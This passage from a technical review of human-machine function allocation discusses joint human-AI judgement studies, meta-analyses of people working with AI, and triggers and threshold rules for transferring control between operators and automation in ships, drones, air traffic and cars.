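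Discussion mattered too, because pairs who could see each other's choices but not talk about them did no better than their better member, even though they learned the right answer after every trial. *Does interaction matter?* found that adopting the more confident person's answer is as accurate as discussion when the two people are nearly equal in ability, but less accurate when they are unequal. People in conversation seem to partly account for how credible the other's confidence is, though in the noise experiment this wasn't enough for the most unequal pairs to benefit from working together.

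### Combining a person with a machine

A computer can combine two judgements without any conversation and learn from past cases how much weight to give each. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, studied this with 4,800 distorted pictures of animals and everyday objects. They collected nearly 29,000 classifications from 145 people, who also rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They then compared these classifications with the output of five image-recognition programs.

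They asked when a person and a program together beat both two people and two programs. The answer depends on how good each is and on how far their judgements go wrong on the same pictures. Let *H* and *M* measure how well the person and the program separate the right label from the wrong ones, relative to the noise in their judgements. Let *c* be the correlation between a person's and a program's judgements, *q* the correlation between two people's and *r* the correlation between two programs'. In their model, the mixed pair wins if

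(*H*² + *M*²  − 2*cHM*) / (1 − *c*²)

is larger than both 2*H*² / (1 + *q*) and 2*M*² / (1 + *r*).

Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the condition with correlations close to their estimates: 0.33 between person and program, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two programs. With these values, *M* has to lie between about 79% and 139% of *H*, a range they describe as "relatively narrow". If person and program were uncorrelated, it would widen to between about 48% and 243%. A program that makes different mistakes from people is therefore useful over a much wider range of ability.

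This result compares a mixed pair with two of the same kind, not with the better individual, so it does not add support for near-equality. By the same formula, a correctly weighted mixed pair never does worse than its better member. Subtracting *H*² from the pair's score leaves (*M* − *cH*)² / (1 − *c*²), which cannot be negative. Bahrami's unequal pairs were hurt by the way they combined their opinions, and a program can avoid that mistake if it is given each side's reliability.

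A program that combines a person's label with a machine's needs past cases with known answers and a measure of how sure each was. On the most distorted pictures, combining only the labels gave 64% accuracy. Including the confidence of both and correcting for their typical errors raised this to 75%. Asking people how sure they are is an easy way to improve accuracy.

Two newer theoretical preprints also emphasise shared errors. A theorem in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) shows that if a person and a machine are each right 80% of the time, combining their answers by confidence can help only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. This limit falls towards zero as both approach perfect accuracy. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models did not naturally meet the conditions it sets out on several sets of real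 forecasting questions. Prompts designed to make the models' errors differ from people's had little effect.

### Experiments in which people used AI

In most experiments, the person sees the machine's suggestion and then decides, and nobody calculates the best combination. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences between these conditions as Hedges' *g*, which is measured roughly in standard deviations.

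| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

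Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust the machine, which matters because the person made the final decision in over 95% of the systems. They compare two tasks from a study by Cabrera and others. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. These figures fit the explanation, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis.

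These results are now dated because the experiments mostly used AI from before the current generation of language models. The average loss was also not stable within that period. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect, positive or negative, when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find papers, read them and extract the results. Almost none of the studies were in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, with an average *g* of +0.53 across 1,955 comparisons. Only 171 comparisons included the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with an average *g* of −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

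So the loss still occurs after a change of technology, though this is not a fully independent replication. The researchers checked the automated process themselves, using only 30 papers at each stage. They also excluded preprints, so the newest models are probably missing.

*AutoAnalysis* found better results when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This finding comes from an exploratory comparison of different experiments, and those that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned the parts in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. Still, the *AutoAnalysis* finding suggests that it is better to give each function to either the person or the AI than to have both judge everything.

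Medical experiments show why a designer should test the machine on its own as well as with its users. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Goh and others in which doctors using the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for doctors without it. The model by itself scored 92%. If the experimenters hadn't tested it alone, they might have concluded that it could do little to improve diagnosis. A test of the pair also has to include cases where the machine is wrong. In another experiment the paper describes, radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when they received incorrect suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

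### What joint judgement can teach about transfers

None of these studies involved transferring control. In joint judgement, both opinions can affect every answer, so a weak partner can cause errors in cases the stronger one would have got right. When control passes between person and machine, the weaker one affects only the cases it handles. The car and driver who exchange control when it snows would each give poor advice in the conditions that suit the other best.

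The 41% threshold is therefore not a limit on transfers, and Bahrami's experiments do not confirm that transfers require nearly equal partners. The experiments may be relevant to graduated transfers, because a much weaker partner could make control worse if the person and the machine contribute equally while both are acting. The participants were not steering anything, so a designer would have to test this directly.

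The case-by-case records are still useful because they show whether the person and the machine fail on different cases, which determines whether passing control between them could help at all. Vaccaro's results also suggest a risk in letting the person choose when to transfer control. If people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to rely on a machine, they may keep control when they should give it up. The designer should therefore test how well people make that choice separately from how well they do the task.

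### Dividing a task changes it

The sorting procedure assumes that a function stays the same when somebody else does the rest of the task. The safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked this assumption in a 2002 paper, *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title mocks the Fitts list ("men are better at, machines are better at"). They argued that giving a machine one part of a task changes the rest of it. Automation creates new work for the person, such as following what the machine is doing, and requires skills that the old task did not.

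An experiment at Delft University of Technology shows both that the Fitts list is useful and that this objection has force. In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 people use a tool on the end of a robot arm to remove simulated damage from a surface, as a worker might polish an aircraft's fan blade. The job had two functions, moving the tool to the right place and pressing down. Everyone tried four fixed allocations of these functions. Pressing where there was no damage, or none left, created new damage.

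| Who positions the tool | Who presses | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The manual baseline |
| Person | Robot | Less physical effort than manual work, and the highest ratings for usefulness and satisfaction |
| Robot | Person | The most frustration, and more new damage than when the roles were reversed |
| Robot | Robot, with the person supervising | The fastest and the least effort, but people felt less useful |

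Under the Fitts list, the person does the positioning, because people are more adaptable, and the machine does the steady pressing. This was clearly the better of the two ways to split the job, but neither was faster than manual work or caused less new damage. The benefits of the recommended split were that it strained people's arms less and that they liked it more.

People who could press well enough while guiding the tool themselves had trouble when the robot guided it. Mol and colleagues suspect that participants had to keep adjusting their pressure to a path they had not chosen. If so, pressing had become a different function, the sort of change Dekker and Woods had in mind, and a test of how well people press during manual work would not have predicted their difficulty.

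The experiment compared fixed allocations in a short session, with a mostly male group and an abstract task, and control never changed hands. It is also weak evidence on whether robots polish better than people, since the researchers had tuned the robot to work near the limit of human performance and made it stray at set points to give the supervisor something to do. But it suggests that after sorting the functions, the designer should test the person and the machine again in the proposed arrangement, and sort again if the failure rates have changed.

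### A claims system in which control never passes back

The New Zealand accident compensation scheme shows how the procedure might work on office decisions. In 2018, the agency said it received about two million claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. It planned to use new software that would classify each accident by looking for words matching a known type, such as a fall or a rugby injury. Claims that were incomplete or matched no type would go to staff.

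A statistical model built from 12 million earlier claims would estimate the chance that each remaining claim deserved acceptance. The software would accept any claim that scored above a threshold. For the rest, a second model would estimate each claim's complexity, and the software would accept the simple ones and send the complex ones to staff.

Checking forms and accepting straightforward claims are in the machine-only group, while declining claims and deciding complex ones are in the people-only group. The "either" group is empty, and no function passes back and forth. Nobody has to take over in a hurry, because a claim can wait in a queue until a member of staff is ready to read it.

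A useful measure of this software is the share of its acceptances that staff would have declined. Overall accuracy would be a poor test because a program that accepted every claim would have agreed with the staff about 96% of the time. To estimate this share, the agency could mix an unmarked random sample of accepted claims into the staff's ordinary work and count the disagreements. If staff declined none of 3,000, the agency could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. That sample would be only 0.15% of a year's claims.

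Claims accepted because they were simple need a separate sample. They fell short of the first threshold, so mistakes are more likely among them, and a single sample of all accepted claims might include too few of them to reveal the higher error rate.

The one-way design also makes the software's mistakes less serious. If the software wrongly accepts a claim, the agency loses some money. Only staff can refuse a claim, and a wrongful refusal could leave an injured person without payment for treatment. The agency can therefore tolerate a higher failure rate from the software than if the software could also refuse claims.

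But the division changes the staff's work, as Dekker and Woods would expect. Suppose the software accepts 80% of all claims, and every claim that should be declined is among the other 20%. Staff who used to decline one claim in 25 would now decline one in five, and would rarely see an ordinary cut or sprain to compare with the difficult cases. The agency would have to measure their error rate again, because the old rate came from a different mix of claims.

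### When the machine changes

A test result applies only to the version of the machine tested. If the supplier replaces the model, the old failure rate is at best a guess at the new one. Even a model that is better on average may fail on different cases, which matters as much as the total when the designer has sorted functions by situation. A function that suited either side may now suit only the machine, or the person may now be too weak by comparison to take it over for practice.

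In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of task leading models can complete 80% of the time was doubling every few months, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This does not measure how fast failures are falling on any particular function, and 80% success is far from one failure in 1,000. But it does mean that last year's comparison of a person and a machine may be out of date.

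Waiting for evidence from normal use is too slow for many functions. A function performed 25 times a day takes 120 days to produce 3,000 cases, and by then the supplier may have released another model. Monitoring after release is still necessary, but the designer should also keep a set of test cases to run before each new version goes into service. The designer should add new cases regularly, because old ones may be in the new model's training data, which would make the model look better than it is.

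An update to the machine calls for a new test of the person too, even though testing people takes more work than rerunning the machine's tests. The person's failure rate when fully engaged may still hold, but her failure rate when she takes over after monitoring depends on the machine she has been watching. If the new version fails less often, she will probably check it less and take over less well.

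## Choosing who may start a transfer and on what signal

After deciding which functions may be transferred, a designer must decide when each transfer should happen and who or what should start it. On the invented ship, the officer might take over collision avoidance whenever she sees fit, or the machine might pass it to her when the water becomes crowded.

### Adaptive, adaptable and hybrid schemes

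In an adaptable scheme, the person starts every transfer. She may know things the machine cannot sense, and no transfer takes her by surprise. But she has to notice that a transfer is needed, decide to make it and carry it out, and she needs help most when she has the least attention to spare. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, point out that she may not have the time or attention for this. They also cite Tulga and Sheridan's finding that very busy people do not plan ahead. An adaptable scheme can therefore fail because an overloaded person never asks for help or a complacent one sees no reason to take over.

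In an adaptive scheme, the machine starts every transfer, so the person doesn't have to decide when to do so, but she still has to notice the change and work out what she now has to do. If the machine assesses the situation incorrectly, its help may be wrong or late. Feigh and colleagues imagine a pilot with a failed engine whose display shows weather updates instead of nearby landing sites. An unnoticed transfer is more dangerous still, because if the machine hands a function to a person who doesn't notice, nobody is performing it.

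Hybrid schemes combine the two. The machine may propose a transfer and wait for approval, or make the transfer and let the person reverse it. A designer can also vary the rule by urgency. Feigh and colleagues describe 1985 work on electronic warfare that separated emergency changes, which the automation makes without consent, from changes that need the operator's approval.

| Scheme | What the person has to attend to | How it tends to fail |
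|---|---|---|
| Adaptable | Noticing the need for a transfer, deciding on it and making it | She is too busy to ask for help, or too complacent to take over |
| Adaptive | Noticing each transfer and finding out what she now has to do | The machine picks a bad moment, or she misses the change |
| Hybrid, with approval | Answering each proposal | She doesn't answer in time |
| Hybrid, with override | Checking each transfer and deciding whether to reverse it | She lets a bad transfer stand or reverses a good one |

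Johnson describes experiments by Sauer and others that compared adaptive with adaptable automation. Under high stress, people with adaptable automation, who controlled the allocation themselves, worked more actively and felt more confident. Under low stress, neither kind clearly improved performance on the main task. These experiments therefore support adaptable automation more for its effects on how people worked and felt than for its effects on their results.

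*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (Li, Sarter and colleagues, 2013) tested a hybrid of adaptive and adaptable automation on simulated robotic arm tasks. The system chose the level of automation by default, but operators could override its choice when they felt the need and had the time. The study compared this hybrid with fixed allocations, a purely adaptive scheme and a purely adaptable one.

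In routine scenarios, the hybrid improved performance and reduced workload, and operators preferred it to the fixed and adaptive schemes. But Li and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to operators' excessive use of high levels of automation. People who are given an override to keep them involved may instead use it to do less. Because a high degree of automation tends to help in routine work and hurt after a failure, good results in routine scenarios do not show whether the hybrid was safer.

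Experiments can test whether a machine should take over or only suggest that the operator hand over control. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* describes test software that can respond to a drop in an operator's performance by either taking over a subtask or alerting the operator to turn on the automation.

### False triggers, missed triggers and the threshold between them

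The scheme needs a trigger, the event or measurement that starts a transfer, unless the person decides entirely on her own judgement. A false trigger burdens the system with a transfer that brings no benefit, while a missed trigger leaves control with the worse performer.

Most triggers are uncertain, and the designer has to decide how strong the evidence must be. Let *q* be the probability that a transfer would help. Let *f* be the extra chance of failure from a needless transfer and *g* the extra chance of failure from leaving out a useful one. Starting the transfer lowers the risk on average if *q* × *g* is larger than (1 − *q*) × *f*, which is the same as

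*q* > *f* / (*f* + *g*)

If a needless transfer adds a 1 in 2,000 chance of failure and a missed one adds 1 in 50, the machine should start a transfer when the chance that one is needed exceeds about 2.4%, even if the transfer is probably unnecessary. If the two errors do equal harm, the threshold is 50%.

However, needless transfers may do more harm as they accumulate. Johnson mentions a study in which people came to distrust automation that changed modes too often or for no clear reason. An operator who has been through many needless transfers may not take the next one seriously.

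Designers also need a rule for when a triggered transfer should end. Feigh and colleagues note that research has focused more on when automation should engage than on how long it should stay on and when to disengage it. They add that unexpected autopilot disengagements have caused aviation accidents.

### Events and elapsed time

An event trigger responds to something outside the person, such as fog, a sensor fault or the start of a descent. The machine can also detect when a task is beyond its abilities. Feigh and colleagues describe a naval system that classified routine targets automatically and changed mode when it had difficulty identifying one, which left the operator free to work on the hard cases.

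The designer can set the threshold from the test results for each situation. Suppose the ship's machine avoids other vessels better than the officer in light traffic, but its failure rate rises with the number of vessels nearby. If at eight vessels that rate exceeds the officer's rate plus the risk added by the transfer, the hand-over should start at eight, or somewhat earlier to give the officer time to take over. A radar miscount can start the hand-over when it isn't needed or prevent it when it is.

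Event triggers are easy to explain, and the person can often see the event coming, but the designer has to think of the event in advance. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, add that an event trigger does not account for how the operator is doing. For example, a rested officer may easily handle eight vessels when a tired one could not.

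Elapsed time is an even simpler trigger. The machine measures the time since the last transfer, and the designer chooses the length of the cycle. This can limit how long a person has to watch a quiet display, and it suits transfers for practice. But the timing ignores the situation, so a transfer may come in the middle of a difficult manoeuvre, and trouble that starts a minute after one transfer won't trigger another. Feigh and colleagues report that experiments with short and long cycles found both benefits and drawbacks, and that researchers consider time alone to be of limited use as a trigger. A designer can make it safer by delaying a scheduled transfer until the traffic is light.

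### Measured performance

A performance trigger starts a transfer when the person's results fall below a set level. Parasuraman and colleagues tested this with 16 young adults, each of whom completed 12 simulated reconnaissance missions of five minutes. Participants identified targets from a drone, gave instructions to a ground robot whenever it stopped, and answered radio messages. They also had to press a key whenever an icon on their map moved, which happened eight times per mission. People often overlook such changes, so the researchers used them to measure participants' awareness of the situation.

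Halfway through an adaptive mission, after four icons had moved, the software checked how many of the moves the participant had noticed. If the score was below 50%, it switched on automatic target recognition, which took over identifying the drone's targets until the mission ended. In the static condition, the aid came on at the same point whatever the score, and in the manual condition it never came on.

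| Result | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed in the second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly in the second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload that participants reported, out of 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Static and adaptive automation both beat manual work on all three measures. Adaptive automation was also significantly better than static automation for icon movements and workload, but not for the questions. Parasuraman and colleagues describe the rise from 42.9% to 57.8% as a 54% improvement in one place and 34% in another, but it is a 35% improvement.

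Parasuraman and colleagues credit this extra gain to giving help only when the person needs it, but the design makes that hard to believe. The software withheld the aid in only four of the 64 adaptive missions. In the other 60, participants received the same aid at the same moment as in the static condition. The researchers report that their results stayed the same when they excluded participants who had not received the aid, so the adaptive condition came out ahead even where the help was identical. Something other than the timing of the aid must explain the difference. The experiment is good evidence that the aid helped, but it provides little evidence that triggering the aid based on performance added any benefit.

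The aid came on so often because the 50% threshold was above what most people could manage. In an earlier experiment with the same simulation, average detection had ranged from 9% to 44% across the conditions.

Four icon movements are also too few to measure anyone's performance well. Someone who notices 60% of movements on average has an 18% chance of noticing fewer than two of four and causing a false trigger. Someone who notices 30% has a 35% chance of noticing at least two, so that the trigger is missed. With 20 movements, the chance of a false trigger falls to 13% and the chance of a missed one to 5%, but 20 movements take more than 12 minutes at the rate used in the experiment. Making a performance trigger more accurate therefore makes it slower, and when events are rare it may be both slow and inaccurate.

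Performance triggers have a further problem once the machine takes over a function, because the person's performance on it can no longer be measured. Parasuraman and colleagues avoided this by measuring a task that the person kept, but they didn't use that measurement to decide when to switch the aid off. Performance triggers also act late, since the person has to do badly before anything happens.

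They may also be unpleasant to work under. In the experiments by Sauer and others, they sometimes raised workload, fatigue and anxiety compared with event triggers or adaptable automation. Johnson suggests that operators worry about losing control whenever they falter.

### Brain activity and other bodily signals

Bodily signals might show that a person is struggling before her work suffers. The usual candidates are heart rate, sweating and the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tried the EEG with 12 students finishing their training as air traffic controllers in Toulouse.

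The method relies on the fact that, as a task becomes harder, theta brain waves tend to strengthen over the front of the head and alpha waves tend to weaken further back. Each student first handled three minutes of easy traffic and three minutes of hard traffic. An algorithm selected the features of these waves that best distinguished easy from hard traffic and gave each feature a weight. During the main test, software calculated the weighted sum of the features eight times a second, averaged it over 30 seconds and compared the average with a threshold.

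Aricò and colleagues set this threshold separately for each student. For every possible value, they calculated the share of the hard sample it would flag correctly and the share of the easy sample it would flag by mistake. They chose the value that came closest to flagging all of the hard sample and none of the easy one. This classified about 75% of the recordings in the calibration samples correctly. The method gives false and missed triggers equal weight, which is reasonable for a change of display but could be badly wrong for a transfer of control.

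In this experiment, crossing the threshold changed only the display. The radar screen hid aircraft that would not enter the student's sector and suppressed all but critical alarms. It also highlighted whichever aircraft was calling and made collision warnings more conspicuous. The student kept control of every function, so the experiment tested a trigger but not a transfer of control.

Each student worked through two 15-minute scenarios, one with the adaptive display and one without. Both began with easy traffic and ended with hard traffic. The software activated the changes more often in the hard part (*p* = 0.04). With the adaptive display, students worked faster (*p* = 0.045), and their EEG index was lower during hard traffic (*p* = 0.04). Their own workload ratings did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.068), although the paper's discussion cites them in support.

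These results are encouraging but tentative. The significant p-values are all close to the usual 0.05 threshold, the researchers ran several tests on 12 people, and the EEG index was both the trigger and a measure of the benefit. The study also had no condition in which the improved display stayed on throughout, so it can't rule out that a tidier radar screen helps at any time and that the EEG added nothing.

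An accuracy of 75% would also cause many false alarms in ordinary work, where overload is rare. Suppose a controller is overloaded for 10 minutes in every 100, and the trigger is right 75% of the time in both states. The trigger will be on for 7.5 of the overloaded minutes and 22.5 of the other 90, so three-quarters of its time on will be false alarms. Real accuracy might be higher, because averaging over 30 seconds removes some noise, or lower, because the trigger has to work for hours after a brief calibration.

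Heart rate is easier to measure. In *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems*, Lagu compared a heart-rate trigger with a performance trigger, each with complete or partial reallocation of the work. Adaptive allocation reduced errors, but the effect of the trigger depended on how much of the work was reallocated. A designer therefore has to choose the trigger and the amount of work it reallocates together.

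### Predicting how well the person would take over

Before a hand-over, a designer most wants to know how well the person would do if she had control. Workload and past performance are only indirect evidence of this. A good prediction would supply *h* + *t*, this person's failure rate at this moment, including the risk added by the transfer. The machine could then hand over whenever the prediction was below *m*, its own failure rate.

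Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2024), in *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails*, looked for signs that could predict how well people perform when they take over from failed automation. Participants managed simulated air traffic while automation resolved conflicts between aircraft. It occasionally missed a conflict, which they then had to resolve themselves. They rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation at intervals. The researchers compared each rating with other people's and also with the person's own average, because a trigger for transferring control has to detect changes in one person during a shift.

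The same team then repeated and extended the experiment with 204 students. Half used the same highly automated system, while the other half used one that only highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same height on converging paths and left the decision to them. Every three minutes, the simulation paused and the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. The automation missed six of the 30 conflicts, on average about three minutes after a set of ratings. Griffiths and colleagues used the average of the last two ratings before each miss to predict whether the student would resolve the conflict and how quickly.

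| A one-point rise above the person's own average in | First experiment | Second experiment, both systems together |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Slower response, by 9.8 seconds for people with high trust | Odds of resolving the conflict 1.36 times higher |
| Fatigue | Response 5.2 seconds faster for people with low average fatigue | Odds 1.40 times lower |
| Workload | No effect | Odds 1.75 times lower |

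None of these three ratings predicted response time in the second experiment when the researchers combined the two systems. Among the students who used the same automation as in the first experiment, changes in trust and fatigue predicted neither speed nor success. A designer relying on the first experiment would have avoided handing control to people whose trust had risen, but the second suggests that these people were, if anything, more likely to succeed.

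Workload is the most promising signal in the second experiment, but its effect on a single decision is modest. If someone normally resolves 80% of the missed conflicts, a 1.75-fold drop in the odds reduces this to about 70%. A trigger based on that difference would often be wrong about a particular hand-over.

About 63% of the variation in whether students resolved a conflict, and 85% of the variation in how fast they did so, came from differences between occasions for the same person. Choosing the best operators would not remove any of this variation, so there is reason to keep looking for a signal that predicts it. But no software acted on the ratings, and neither experiment set a threshold, so the effect of false and missed predictions remains unknown. In practice, questions every three minutes would also take up the attention the scheme is meant to protect. Griffiths and colleagues suggest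 replacing the questions with measures such as eye tracking and heart-rate variability, though they acknowledge doubts about how well bodily measures reflect what people are thinking and feeling.

### Do some triggers work better than others?

In Johnson's meta-analysis, triggers based on the person's state had the largest benefits, followed by those based on events. Triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits. This ranking agrees with the complaints about performance triggers in the experiments by Sauer and others, but it comes without figures.

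Eligible studies were experiments or quasi-experiments on people, published in English between January 2000 and August 2025. They compared automation whose level could change with fixed automation or manual work, and reported enough statistics to calculate an effect on performance, safety, workload, trust or learning. Johnson searched two databases and several journals, found 280 records, read about 50 papers in full and kept 35.

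The analysis found improvements of about 0.3 standard deviations in safety measures, 0.35 in task performance (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60), 0.50 in workload (0.25 to 0.75) and 0.40 in trust. The intervals for safety, performance and workload have exactly the same width, which would be a strange coincidence if they came from different sets of measurements.

The paper does not list the 35 studies. Its references include the EEG experiment by Aricò and colleagues, in which no function was transferred, but a reader cannot tell whether the averages include it. The references omit some studies that the text cites. Johnson also promises statistics on how much the results varied between studies but does not give them.

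The analysis also combines schemes in which the machine starts the change with schemes in which the person does, so it cannot show which is better. And it pools comparisons with manual work and comparisons with fixed automation, which mixes the benefit of having automation at all with the benefit of being able to change it. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the adaptive condition was 35 percentage points better than manual work at detecting icon movements but only 15 points better than fixed automation.

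Designers can also combine triggers. *Implementing Adaptive Function Allocation* reports an aviation simulation whose results favoured triggers based on both the operator's performance and the state of the mission. Requiring two signals to agree reduces false triggers but misses more real cases. If the controller's workload trigger had to agree with a second one that was also right 75% of the time, and their errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 22.5 minutes to about 5.6. Correct activation would also fall, from 7.5 minutes to about 5.6, so the pair would miss 44% of the overload.

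On this evidence, events are the best trigger for a transfer wherever the designer can name them in advance and test how both the person and the machine handle them. Signals from the person are too unreliable to start a transfer of a dangerous function on their own, but they could still help delay a hand-over that can wait, or prompt the person to consider one.

### Two thresholds to prevent flickering

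A measurement that hovers around a single threshold will keep crossing it, and control will switch back and forth between person and machine. Averaging the measurement over time helps, and Aricò and colleagues chose 30 seconds partly to limit how often the display changed. But averaging also adds delay. If the signal jumps from its level during easy work to its level during hard work, a 30-second average takes about 15 seconds to pass the halfway point.

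A better remedy is to use separate thresholds for handing control to the machine and for handing it to the person. The break-even conditions already imply this, since control stays where it is whenever the competence gap is smaller than the loss from transferring it.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives a rule of this kind from a model called Flip-Team. The model tracks who has control and the state of the equipment, such as a drone's height and speed. At each step, the person and the machine each either do nothing or request a change.

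| Who has control | Who asks for a change | Who has control next |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Both | Machine |
| Person | One or neither | Person |
| Machine | Both | Person |
| Machine | Only the person | Person with probability *p*, otherwise machine |
| Machine | Only the machine, or neither | Machine |

The variable *p* is the probability that the person goes through with an override without a prompt from the machine. It is high for an alert operator and low for one who is tired or very trusting.

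Each step adds a penalty that depends on who is flying, such as the drone's distance from its target height. Each request adds another penalty for the attention it takes or the risk of the change. This is a dynamic game because two players make a series of choices that affect each other, but both want to minimise the same total penalty. Banik and Hovakimyan solve it backwards from the last step, picking at each step the pair of choices with the lowest expected future penalty.

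Let *D* be the person's advantage, which is how much lower the expected future cost would be with the person in control than with the machine. *D* is negative if the machine would do better. Let *j* be the cost of a request by the person and *k* the cost of a request by the machine. When the machine has control, a request by the person alone costs *j* and succeeds with probability *p*. The average gain is *pD*, so the request is worth making if *D* is more than *j*/*p*. If both ask, the transfer is certain but costs *j* + *k*, so it is worth making if *D* is more than *j* + *k*. Handing control back to the machine always needs both requests, and is worth doing only if *D* is below −(*j* + *k*).

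In their drone example, Banik and Hovakimyan set *j* to 0.3 and *k* to 0.2, and during the main part of the descent *p* is 0.7. The person should then take over once *D* exceeds 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and control should return to the machine once *D* falls below −0.5. (Their costs grow with the square of the drone's distance from its target, but fixed numbers are enough to show the principle.)

The table shows ten invented readings of *D*, and the machine is in control at the start. The single-threshold rule gives control to whichever side is better at that moment.

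| Reading | *D* | In control with one threshold at 0 | In control with thresholds at 0.43 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | Person | Machine |
| 2 | −0.1 | Machine | Machine |
| 3 | 0.3 | Person | Machine |
| 4 | 0.5 | Person | Person |
| 5 | 0.2 | Person | Person |
| 6 | −0.1 | Machine | Person |
| 7 | 0.1 | Person | Person |
| 8 | −0.3 | Machine | Person |
| 9 | −0.6 | Machine | Machine |
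| 10 | −0.2 | Machine | Machine |

The single threshold causes six transfers, and the pair causes two. But with the pair, control sometimes stays with the slightly worse side, as at reading 8.

The model also shows when a machine should ask for help instead of waiting for the person to step in. If *p* falls to 0.3, acting alone is worthwhile for the person only when *D* exceeds 1, while a joint change is worthwhile when *D* exceeds 0.5, so the machine should ask. Waiting for the person gives the lower threshold only if *p* is above *j*/(*j* + *k*), which is 0.6 for these values of *j* and *k*.

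Implementations of the model should use its table of costs, because the printed theorem gives a different answer when *p* is small. When *p* is 0.3, for example, control changes hands under the theorem as soon as *D* passes about 0.29, although a hand-over does more harm than good until *D* reaches 0.5.

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a target height over three seconds. A second control program, which corrected errors more aggressively, stood in for the person. Over 1,000 runs, Flip-Team had an average penalty of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for the simulated person alone and 45.6 for the machine alone. Flip-Team's penalty was therefore 6% and 11% lower, though the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%.

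A rule that gave control to the person whenever the drone was far from its target did worst, with a cost of 55.3. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switching, but the rule switched an average of 0.92 times per run, compared with 1.8 for Flip-Team, so its transfers must have come at the wrong moments.

Flip-Team had the correct value of *p* in this test, but a real system would have to estimate it. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest counting how often the person overrides the machine when it has control and has not asked for help. That count would be low for an inattentive person, but also for an attentive one whose machine seldom needs correcting. To tell the two apart, a designer would have to look only at occasions when an override was justified.

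The right distance between the thresholds depends partly on how noisy the measurement is. Suppose *D* is really 0 and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single threshold at 0 would change control on half of all readings. With thresholds at 0.43 and −0.5, a reading causes a needless hand-over about 1.6% of the time and a needless hand-back about 0.6% of the time. At one reading a second, there would still be a needless hand-over about once a minute, so a fast sensor also needs some averaging. An unmistakable event, such as the loss of a sensor, should bypass the averaging, because a delay of 15 seconds could use up the time the person needs to take over.

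## Handing control to the person

A trigger starts a hand-over, but the person doesn't have effective control until she has looked at the situation, understood it and begun to act on it well. A driver may need between two seconds and almost half a minute to do this, and a car on a motorway travels about 30 metres every second.

### The steps of a hand-over

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway while the person in the driver's seat reads a newspaper. Its cameras detect roadworks ahead, where the lane markings it depends on are missing, so the car has to warn the driver with a sound, a light or a vibration. It should also tell her why she needs to take over and what is around the car, such as a closed lane ahead and a lorry alongside.

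The driver looks up, works out what is happening and decides what to do. She puts down her newspaper, takes the wheel and moves her feet to the pedals. After she starts steering, she may need several more seconds to settle the car in its lane, and the machine should not withdraw completely until she has done so. If she doesn't respond in time, the machine has to fall back on something it can do alone, such as stopping.

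A request to take over can draw a driver's eyes to the dashboard just when she needs to look at the road. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Pipkorn and others in which drivers directed 75% of their gaze at the road when driving manually, but only 41% when the car drove itself. After a request to take over, the share going to the instruments rose to 40%, and it fell below 30% once they had control. In their own simulator study of 34 drivers, Cai and colleagues also found that gaze moved between the road and the car's displays during transfers. A spoken explanation would leave the driver's eyes free to watch the road.

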